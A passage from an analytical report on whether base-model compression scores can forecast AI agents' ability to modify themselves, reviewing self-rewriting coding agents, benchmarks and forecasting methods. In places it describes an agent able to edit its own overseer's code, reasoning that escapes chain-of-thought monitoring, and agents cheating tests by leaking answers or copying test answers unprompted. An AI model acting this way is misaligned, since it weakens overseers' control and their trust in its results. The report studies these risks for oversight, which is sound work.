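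This is a problem for BPC even in the case most favourable to it, where the developer changes the training settings but keeps the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such changes barely affected the relationship between a base model's loss and its loss on test answers. Han and colleagues also kept the data fixed, but the relationship between loss and ability no longer held after they fine-tuned the models. A regulator who ranked these three models by loss would have judged the least capable one the most dangerous.

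This may be because stronger weight decay makes a model easier to retrain. Models trained with more weight decay overfitted their training data less, and a simple classifier could identify the topic or mood of a text more accurately from their internal states. A developer who cares only about the final agent has good reason to accept a slightly higher loss in the base model.

Despite the exceptions, models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning than others in their group. But each group had at most ten models, none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning didn't include programming. Han and colleagues also think that for very large models with long training runs, a much lower loss may matter more than being easy to retrain.

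### Success within k attempts

A more direct way to estimate what post-training could get out of a base model is to let the model attempt each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. With a 0.2% chance per attempt, that falls to 6%. Both models would look incompetent on a test that allows one attempt per problem. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that happen, and the first model produces far more of them.

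*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how early in pre-training reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities. They pre-trained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to the copies. The copy saved after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, and about 18% after reinforcement learning. The early copies were unreliable, and with some random seeds reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

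Saved copies that solved more maths problems within k attempts before reinforcement learning also tended to solve more afterwards, on both easy and hard problems. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the earlier success rate as a low-compute check on whether reinforcement learning will help. That rate predicts a model's final performance better than it predicts the improvement. A version with 4 billion parameters started higher on the hard problems than the smaller one but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pre-training led to much larger gains. The training data again had an effect that a general measure of quality would not reveal.

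Results from copies saved partway through training may also not apply to finished models. Qi and colleagues compared a copy saved 40 billion tokens into a longer run with a model whose full training schedule was planned for 40 billion. The two had nearly equal general scores, 49.1% and 49.4%. After the same fine-tuning, the saved copy solved 9.4% of the easiest competition problems within 16 attempts, and the finished model solved 18.0%.

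For code, this measurement is easy to automate because tests can check each attempt. A developer could have a base model try to improve a training script and count how often at least one of 100 attempts passes. This takes much more compute than measuring BPC, since the model has to write every attempt and a computer has to run it, but much less than post-training the model to see whether it can do the job. It also measures the ability that matters for the forecast, and would show a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 100 well before the model could do the job reliably.

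### How many bits of adaptation a model needs

A February 2026 study measures the distance between a base model and a useful one in bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, start from the hypothesis that models learn most of what they know in pre-training and that later training only brings it to the surface. To make this precise, they define the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ:

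C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program includes everything someone has to add to the model: instructions, examples, extra weights and the script that applies them. Standard Python libraries don't count towards its length. If a base model needs only a sentence of instructions to solve 70% of a set of maths problems, the complexity at 70% is a few hundred bits. If it needs a gigabyte of new weights, the complexity is about 8 billion bits.

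No general method can find the shortest program, so the team looked for short ones in three ways. Some programs add a prompt with a few solved problems. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers. The longest contain new weights. The team compressed the prompts and training examples with arithmetic coding, using the model's own predictions. For each length, they kept the program with the best score.

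Before adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better than that.

Base models usually needed far more information to reach their best possible results. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its highest maths score and 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) to reach its highest score for following instructions. After post-training, adding more than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference on either task. Post-training had therefore reduced the information needed for near-best performance by a factor of roughly 500 for maths and 2,500 for following instructions.

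Part of this reduction arose because the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, so the model had already received some of the adaptation that the base model needed. The team ran two further tasks to separate out this effect. The same caution would apply to self-modification, because companies that train models on AI research tasks would make those tasks look easy to reach, and the tasks would in fact be easy to reach for those models.

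The larger figures are also loose upper bounds. The SmolLM3 base model, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score. That is roughly the size of all its weights at two bytes each, so the program used was probably a complete retrained copy of the model. The maths examples took up only about 4 megabytes, and a much smaller program that contained them and repeated the training might have scored nearly as well.

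### Whether adaptation length would make a better warning

Adaptation length has clear advantages over BPC for this forecast. It depends on whether the model does the task, so a model gains nothing by matching the wording of other people's files. It also measures how close a model is to an ability it does not yet show. Suppose the task is to speed up a training script fourfold without breaking it, and the target is success in half of all attempts. If one base model needs a gigabyte of adaptation to reach that target, its successor a megabyte and the next a paragraph of instructions, developers can see the ability approaching before any model has it by default. Adaptation length counts prompts, fine-tuning data and new weights in the same unit, so it covers post-training and at least the simpler parts of a scaffold.

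Vergara-Browne and colleagues think it could similarly be used to judge how much publicly releasing a model's weights would help someone do something unsafe. They didn't test any programming tasks, so it is unknown how well it would work for code.

Adaptation length would take far more work to measure than BPC, which requires one pass over a few million characters. Measuring adaptation length requires a scored task, a supply of training examples, and many fine-tuning runs with different methods and settings, all repeated for every new model. Outsiders could do this only with access to the weights. For self-modification, someone would also have to collect solved examples of the behaviour that the measurement is meant to help predict.

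The errors also make a model look safer than it is. Finding a short program proves that an ability is close, but failing to find one doesn't rule this out, because a better search might succeed. The definition counts a program's length but ignores its running time, so a few lines of code that generate practice problems and run reinforcement learning for a month would count as a very short program, even if the month cost millions of dollars. One way to correct this would be to add the logarithm of the running time, as Levin did for Kolmogorov complexity. A developer who wants a figure soon would probably do better to start by measuring success within k attempts.

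### Longer reasoning, tools and context

After post-training, a model can solve more problems by making several attempts at each, which changes neither its weights nor its BPC. One of Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models solved 27.8% of its maths problems with a single answer and 34.8% with the most common of 16 answers. For 58.4% of the problems, at least one of the 16 was right, but with maths someone still has to work out which one. A coding agent can run its tests and keep the program that passes, so with good tests it can solve nearly all the problems for which at least one attempt is right.

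Tools also help an agent succeed by letting it run its code and fix its errors. A larger context lets it read more of a codebase before changing it. BPC could reflect part of this gain, but not if the tester gives every model the same short context, as Huang and colleagues did.

Training models to reason at length has had a larger effect. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023 and describes the method as unlocking pre-trained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Three years later, reasoning models could operate computers and carry out research projects. OpenAI's base models changed much less over most of that time. The company measured the loss of 13 of them, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in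 pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

At the earlier rate, loss fell by only about 0.07 in a little over three years, during which OpenAI went from the first ChatGPT model to agents that write software. At the new rate, a fall of that size takes less than six months. An alarm triggered by a rapid drop in loss would not have gone off when reasoning models arrived, but would have gone off in 2026.

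Post-training and scaffolds should not get all the credit for progress before 2026. A small fall in average loss can accompany a large rise in the chance of writing a correct program, and reasoning training probably works better on a better base model. On their own, the scores from Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code don't separate the base model's contribution from that of later training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's measurements as evidence that pre-training continues to improve, which is compatible with large gains from other sources.

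According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki's own post lists four difficulties with a perplexity limit, including that it doesn't account for advances outside pre-training.

### Reasoning without written steps

The best evidence that a base model's score still matters after post-training comes from problems that models solve without writing out any steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that the ability to solve such problems improves as base-model perplexity falls, and closely follows improvements in pre-training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what their fine-tuned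 versions can do without written reasoning.

A model that predicts an ordinary file can't write out intermediate steps. To predict the twentieth Fibonacci number in a test file, it has to find the answer within the computation for that token, while a reasoning agent could write out the whole sequence first. BPC therefore measures something close to reasoning without written steps, which may be why it tracks that ability even when it is a poor guide to longer reasoning.

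BPC may therefore matter to the fourth link, from self-modification to harm. Developers judge what an agent intends partly by reading its chain of thought. A model that can plan a change to its own code without writing the plan down is harder to supervise, even if it is no better at programming. A fall in base-model perplexity could be a sign that this oversight is weakening, which would be useful to know whether or not perplexity forecasts self-modification.

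But perplexity would also miss part of that problem. Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its internal state through the same layers several times, doing more computation before each token. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models, which happen after or alongside ordinary pre-training, can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. The relationship also needs checking at other companies, as draganover urges.

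### What a base-model score can bound

A base model's BPC can't set an upper limit on the abilities of agents built from it. Weight decay can make a model with a higher loss perform better after fine-tuning than one with a lower loss, and a developer can add reasoning training, tools and repeated attempts without changing the base model.

A base model's loss can give a rough floor for the ability of the agent built from it. If a new base model has a lower loss than the last one, and the developer keeps the same training data and post-training recipe, the new agent will probably be at least as capable as the old one. This tendency has known exceptions, and it may not hold if the developer changes the data. Very little adaptation may be enough to bring out the base model's ability, as with Olmo3-32B's 545 bytes.

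The base model limits reinforcement learning in one way. If the model needs 40 bits to encode a working modification, given the task, it produces that modification about once in a trillion attempts, which is too rare to train on. But average BPC doesn't measure how many bits a particular solution takes. The limit can also change, because practice on easier problems or a few worked examples may make the harder solution much more likely.

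A low BPC is therefore a good reason to test a model for self-modification, but a high BPC doesn't justify skipping the test. BPC stays fixed once pre-training ends, so it can give at most one warning per base model. Developers would have to measure success on realistic modifications again after each round of post-training, and whenever they give the agent better tools or more time to reason.

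## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Several research groups have built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds to score better on programming tests. Their experiments show how much an agent can change while its BPC stays the same. The results bear mainly on the second link, from writing good programs to modifying AI systems well. They provide little evidence about the third link, because the researchers set up the loop and told the agents to improve themselves.

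### From proof to trial and error

The ideal for an agent that rewrites its own code is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It changes its code only after finding a formal proof that the change would raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goal. The theory accounts for the time the search for a proof takes, and for the fact that the machine can't try a change and then start again.

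For an agent built on a language model, such proofs are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which might help an agent or confuse it, depending on how its model learned to work. Their system replaces the proof with a test and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, which at first holds one simple coding agent. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
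2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, and the edited copy is its child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

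The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub. An agent solves a problem if its change passes the tests. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The modifications were ordinary engineering. The first agent could only view and overwrite whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace selected text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. In a version where the first agent made all the modifications and didn't benefit from any of them, the early gains soon tapered off. Another version, which always built on the latest agent, also did worse because one bad change held back every later agent.

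*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system, SICA, in which the best agent so far always writes the next version. Its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. In an earlier system, the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that improves other programs also worked on its own code. As Robeyns and colleagues point out, it was not a general coding agent, and its creators tested it only on small algorithmic problems.

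Both newer systems fall well short of a Gödel machine. Their agents couldn't change the underlying model, and those in the Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep.

### What the loop selects for

SICA's score did not rise steadily, going from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, chance alone would typically move a score by about 7 points, so the highest score among 16 agents overstates how good that agent is. The upward trend is still clear, since the first three agents scored 14% to 17% and the last two scored 51% and 53%.

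Part of the improvement also depended on the time limit. SICA's agents had five minutes per task, and Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early progress to faster file editing. On mathematics and science questions, where the model needed little help from its tools, self-modification made almost no difference. One of SICA's models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two sets by itself, while the whole system averaged 76%. Some features that SICA added to encourage reasoning may have interrupted the model's own reasoning.

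Programming skill made up half of the score that SICA used to pick the best agent. A quarter depended on spending little money and a quarter on finishing quickly, so an agent that immediately gave up on every task would have scored 0.5. With equal weight for the four test sets in the main run and no penalties for running out of time, the first agent would have scored about 0.59 and the last about 0.68. If the tasks had counted for 30% and money and time for 35% each, giving up would have beaten the first agent. A loop like this improves whatever its designers measure, so a small mistake in the formula can make it optimize for something useless.

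It can also weaken safeguards that the formula leaves out. SICA includes an overseer, a second model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default and can stop it. The agent can edit the overseer's code. If the overseer's calls count towards the agent's costs, the agent could raise its score by running the overseer less often.

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and kept a record of every modification so that people could trace each agent's ancestry. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But they warn that if the tests don't cover safety, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next, and that repeated edits could make an agent's code too complicated for people to understand. They raise the idea of a part of the system that agents can't modify and that can halt the rest.

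### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a better programming score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. They treat the search as a family tree and call an agent together with all its descendants a clade. An agent's self-improvement potential, which they call clade-metaproductivity (CMP), is

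CMP(a) = E[the highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends].

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. E is the expected value, used because modifications and tests depend partly on chance. An agent with a mediocre score has a high CMP if one of its descendants is likely to score very well.

A search with access to every agent's true CMP could provably make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that repeating a test doesn't change its expected result, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount.

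Nobody knows the true CMP during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks, and its two children solve 12 of 30 each. Agent B solves only 8 of 20, but its children solve 17 and 16 of 30. A scores higher than B, 50% to 40%, but A's clade (A and its descendants) solves 34 of 80 (43%), while B's solves 41 of 80 (51%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B's clade for further modification. The choice is partly random, but becomes less so as the budget runs out.

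After each search had finished, the researchers compared the score it had used to select agents with the best average score among each agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself. For the pooled estimate, they also left out the branch containing the best descendant, because the estimate would otherwise have included part of the result it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations. The weighted figures count an agent more heavily if its estimate rests on more tests.

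| Score used for selection | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (the agent's own results) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (the agent's own results) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (the clade's results) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Using the weighted figures, an agent's own programming results therefore account for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in how good its descendants become. This is a serious problem for the second link, because even a perfect forecast of an agent's programming score would poorly predict what the agent could turn itself into.

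The evidence is limited partly because each method produced its own family tree, so the correlations describe different sets of agents. Without the weighting, the pooled estimate has only a small advantage on SWE-bench Verified. Agents in one search also tend to have similar scores, which lowers any correlation, so the programming score might predict much more across agents that differ widely.

The pooled estimate led to slightly better agents. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the share solved from 40% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA. The difference between the top two is only two tasks, though the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time. In a longer search on all 500 tasks, it improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent also did better than its ancestor on 207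 tasks from outside the search, solving 40.1% against 34.8%.

The pooled estimate comes late for an early warning because a new agent has no descendants. At first the estimate uses only the agent's own results, and it improves only as the agent modifies itself. Developers could use it to monitor a search that is already under way, but not to decide whether to start one.

BPC can't explain why some agents in a search scored higher or had better descendants than others, because all the agents in a search used the same models and so had the same BPC. In every SWE-bench Verified search, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5-mini ran the resulting agents. In the Polyglot searches, two Qwen3-Coder models filled these roles. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the model changes, so models with lower BPC might still be better at self-modification.

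### What happens when the model changes

Zhang and colleagues tested different models in the scaffolds of their first agent and their best one. Switching from the first scaffold to the best raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini, and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude scored lower than o3-mini in the first scaffold but far higher in the best one, so a test with one scaffold can badly underestimate what a model could do with another. A good measure of the model itself would be useful, and BPC might be one, but the researchers didn't measure it.

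The modifications in that comparison already existed, but Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, tested how well different models make their own. Their agent starts with only a command line and writes tools while it works on a problem. After each step, it receives a prompt to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent discards the tools when the task ends, so this isn't lasting self-modification, but it requires much the same skill. The table compares this agent with one that has only the command line, on a sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on all 500.

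| Model | 50 tasks, command line only | 50 tasks, own tools | 500 tasks, command line only | 500 tasks, own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44% | 14% | – | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58% | 64% | – | – |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60% | 58% | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62% | 76% | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 74.2% | 77.4% |

GPT-5-Nano failed to identify the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. The results on 50 tasks support this, but those on all 500 mostly don't. On the full set, all four models gained between 3 and 5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, which started with the highest score, gained no more than GPT-5-Mini. A better reading is that a model needs some minimum level of ability to make useful tools, and the benefit changes little above that level.

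An ordinary programming score would not have identified that minimum. Another Claude model in the 50-task comparison started at 46%, almost level with GPT-5-Nano, and rose to 50% when it made its own tools, while GPT-5-Nano lost 30 points. If a direct test of programming can't distinguish these two models, code compression, which is supposed to predict the results of such tests, probably can't either.

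*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of a weaker and a stronger modifier. Its method, Self-HPO, changes both the scaffold and the weights. The model first studies its own failures and proposes six new versions of its scaffold. The system keeps the best version, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to work within it. The system tests the next round of scaffold changes on tasks that the model never solved during training.

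After two rounds, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters went from 61.0% to 69.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The new scaffold with the old weights scored 64.5%, and the new weights with the old scaffold scored 64.4%. Combining the two raised the score by 8.5 points, more than the 6.9-point sum of their separate gains.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposing the scaffold changes, while the Qwen model still did the tasks. The final score was only 2.1 points higher than before, at 71.6%. The second link holds here, since the stronger model made better modifications. But a much weaker model had already achieved most of the gain, so a warning triggered only by a model as capable as Opus 4.8 would have come too late.

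### Rankings of models that build agents

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare how well models build or improve AI systems. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 assignments. The coding agent, or builder, had to create a new agent from a written description in ten of them, add features to an existing agent in another ten, and raise an existing agent's benchmark score in the last five. The builder saw a few example cases, and the researchers then ran the finished agent on unseen ones. AIE-Bench, a related test, covers only improvements to an existing scaffold.

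The first two columns of results are average scores out of 100. The last is the fraction of the gap between the original agent's score and 100 that the builder closed. It is negative if the builder made the agent worse.

| Builder | Creating an agent | Adding features | Raising a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
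| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

The two DeepSeek models did best at creating agents and worst at raising scores. These figures give a rank correlation of −0.5 between the two kinds of assignment, so no single measure, whether BPC or a programming score, could rank the builders correctly on both.

But much of that disagreement may be noise. Only five of the 25 attempts to raise a score made a difference that the researchers could distinguish from chance, and one builder can produce very different agents from the same assignment. On one assignment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts. When the researchers averaged three attempts each by three builders, GPT-5.6 Sol never scored higher than a newer DeepSeek model, and the small Qwen model came last on every kind of assignment. The DeepSeek model also ran the finished agents and judged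 some of them, which might have helped it. A rough measure of general ability could probably have identified the Qwen model as the weakest, but it would have been much less useful for ranking the others.

How good an agent's code looked was also a poor guide to whether the agent worked. The researchers had a model grade the source code of every newly created agent. With the Qwen model excluded, the average code grade was 44.2 for agents that failed completely and 45.8 for the rest. BPC has a similar weakness, because it measures how well a model predicts what code looks like.

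In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to self-modification that could compound. They gave six systems four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1.0 is perfect. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Luna the worst, 0.117. More than two fifths of the attempts scored below 0.1, meaning that they did worse than the original algorithm or produced nothing usable.

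In this test, the ranking did seem to follow general ability. Within each family, the models that cost more to run did better: Opus 5 outperformed Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed Terra, which outperformed Luna.

But the amount of reasoning mattered at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.065 with reasoning turned off and 0.228 at the highest setting. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six systems, and the reasoning setting has no effect on BPC. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of attempts that changed how the model learns, instead of adjusting things like training time, rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest.

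By November 2026, one system could match human engineers on tasks of this kind. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had agents build six parts of the process that produces an AI agent, from pre-training to the scaffold, starting from minimal code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat established human-built software on all six. Its overall index was 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Each task had a clear number to improve, which makes the tasks easier to check than AgentSWE's written descriptions. AgentSWE also didn't include Opus 5.5.

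None of these studies reports BPC for the models it tested, so the rankings can't confirm or refute a link between BPC and skill at building AI systems. The studies do show that changing the number of attempts, the scaffold or the reasoning settings can change the result as much as switching models.

### Compression as the goal of the loop

In some experiments the agent's task is to lower another model's loss. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, from March 2026, gives an agent a single training script and lets it change anything, including the model's architecture. Each run trains a small model for five minutes, and the goal is a lower loss on text held back from training. An agent can try about 100 changes overnight. Speedruns instead fix the loss that the model must reach and measure how quickly the training code reaches it.

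These experiments involve two models, the agent and a small model that it trains. The agent's BPC stays the same throughout, and the small model's BPC measures how good the agent's modifications were. The experiments test the second link fairly directly, because the agent does part of the work of producing a successor.

According to Chi and colleagues, the changes agents make in autoresearch resemble a search for better settings, such as the learning rate, and do worse than standard optimization programs that use no language model. Finding better settings to lower the loss is still useful, but it isn't evidence that the agent can design new training methods.

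Improvements found in five-minute runs may also fail to carry over to much larger models, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues' scaling laws did. An agent told only to minimize loss would have chosen the wrong weight decay in Han and colleagues' experiments.

The pre-training task in Singularity-Bench allows much longer runs. An agent has 12 hours on four powerful processors to design and train a language model from scratch, and its score is the model's perplexity on 4,007 private documents. All agents must use the same tokenizer so that the models' perplexities are comparable. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as a published recipe for a billion-parameter model run on the same hardware. Zhou and colleagues also include a task that isn't scored by loss. The agent continues training an existing model, and its score is the model's accuracy after a fixed round of reinforcement learning.

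Perplexity can exaggerate an improvement even when nobody cheats. In one AI4AI-Bench task, agents had to remove weights from a model while keeping its perplexity low. One submission cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the way to 1, the perplexity of perfect prediction. But the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell from 3.98 to 2.79 nats, only 30% of the way to zero. Chi and colleagues therefore score the task on the logarithm. Even the 30% is hard to interpret, because nobody knows the irreducible loss. If it were 2 nats, the submission would have achieved 60% of the possible reduction.

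Repeated trials produce false improvements too. If random variation between training runs had a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte, the best of 100 changes that do nothing would appear to improve the model by about 0.005. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some that are due to luck, unless someone repeats the runs or tests the final model on new text.

An agent can also cheat, by training on the test files or by letting the model see the token it should predict. A model that sees every next token has a perplexity of 1 but can't write anything, because the next token doesn't exist until the model has produced it. So Singularity-Bench also has each model complete 500 private passages, and rejects any model that gets none right.

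A partial leak would be harder to catch. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats per token and the leak gives it the answer for one token in ten. Its average loss falls to 2.7 nats and its perplexity falls from 20.1 to 14.9, but its writing could remain almost normal. The benchmark uses a second model to judge whether the reported perplexity is plausible given how well the first one completes the passages, and this second model would have to detect a fairly small mismatch.

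Agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is out of reach. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents almost always refused direct instructions to find and exploit weaknesses in the test. The researchers then gave them an ordinary agent-building task but withheld the language model access that the finished agent would need. The coding agent clearly broke the rules in seven of eight trials. During a normal run, GPT-5.3-Codex copied out the test answers unprompted. These results are relevant to the fourth link because an agent that cheats to lower a loss could pass the cheat on to the system it is building.

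If a company uses an agent's genuine improvements to train its next model, it would see any fall in BPC only after the agent had rewritten the training code. The fall could still serve as a warning about what the new model might do to its own successor. To learn about the agent's changes, developers would have to review them before starting the training run.

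## Forecasts of coding ability checked against later results

Watching an agent rewrite training code reveals that ability only after the agent has used it. A warning has to come earlier, and testing a warning measure means making forecasts with it and checking them against later results.

Huang and colleagues fitted their line to models whose coding scores they already knew, and the alarm based on that line also relied on known scores. A forecaster has to make a prediction first and then test it on later models. Researchers who can't wait run a backtest, in which they fit a method to earlier models and measure its error on later ones that they held out. This is still easier than a real forecast, because the researchers choose their methods and benchmarks knowing how the field developed.

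### What compression would have to add

A forecaster already knows a model's release date, often has an estimate of its training compute, and can look up its scores on existing benchmarks. The incremental value of BPC is how much adding it improves a forecast based on that information.

A measure can look excellent by itself and still have little incremental value. Suppose BPC, release date and coding score each have a correlation of 0.9 with the other two (ignoring the minus signs). Release date alone then explains 81% of the variation in scores. The correlation between BPC and score among models of the same date is the partial correlation,

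(r_BS − r_BD × r_SD) / √((1 − r_BD²)(1 − r_SD²)) = (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.47,

where B is BPC, S is the score and D is the date. Adding BPC raises the explained share from 81% to 85% and cuts the typical error by only 12%.

In Huang and colleagues' data, controlling for model size barely weakened the correlation between bits per character (BPC) and coding scores. Release dates and earlier coding scores would be stronger baselines than model size for testing how well BPC predicts coding ability.

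### The prediction of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known prediction of coding ability while it was training GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two accurate forecasts, both extrapolated from smaller models. One was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which is close to what BPC measures. The other was for its pass rate on part of HumanEval, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute.

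The formula for the pass rate was

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k),

where C is training compute, E is the average over problems, and α and k are fitted constants. As an illustration, suppose every problem has the same pass rate, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.7. A model with a pass rate of 10% starts at 2.30. After three such increases, the left side is 0.79, which is a pass rate of 45%.

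The left side is itself a kind of loss, but unlike BPC it gives full credit for any program that passes.

The method also can't forecast performance on problems that the small models never solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. These are the problems where a warning matters most. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and the GPT-4 Technical Report notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

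OpenAI predicted both code loss and pass rate from compute, so the result shows that a company with a stable training recipe can forecast coding ability, but not that code loss would have improved the forecast.

### Forecasting from a few shared abilities

Outsiders can't train a series of small models for every developer. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They assumed that a few underlying abilities account for most benchmark scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities.

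The method first uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination alone captures about 80% of that variation. Within a model family, the combined scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The method then fits an S-shaped curve relating the combined scores to results on the test of interest.

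Ruan and colleagues report that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-curves that could be predicted from smaller models' results. They also report that scores on simpler, non-agentic tests precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents.

This makes existing benchmarks a serious alternative to BPC. If BPC is just an estimate of general ability, as Tan and colleagues' results suggest, it adds little once a few benchmark scores are known. BPC could still help before anyone has run benchmarks on a model, or if it contains information about programming that the benchmarks don't.

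### Forecasts for agents in 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best available model's scores. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure of ability, either Ruan and colleagues' first combined score or an Elo rating, which is calculated from users' choices between two models' answers.

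They backtested the methods on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
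| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

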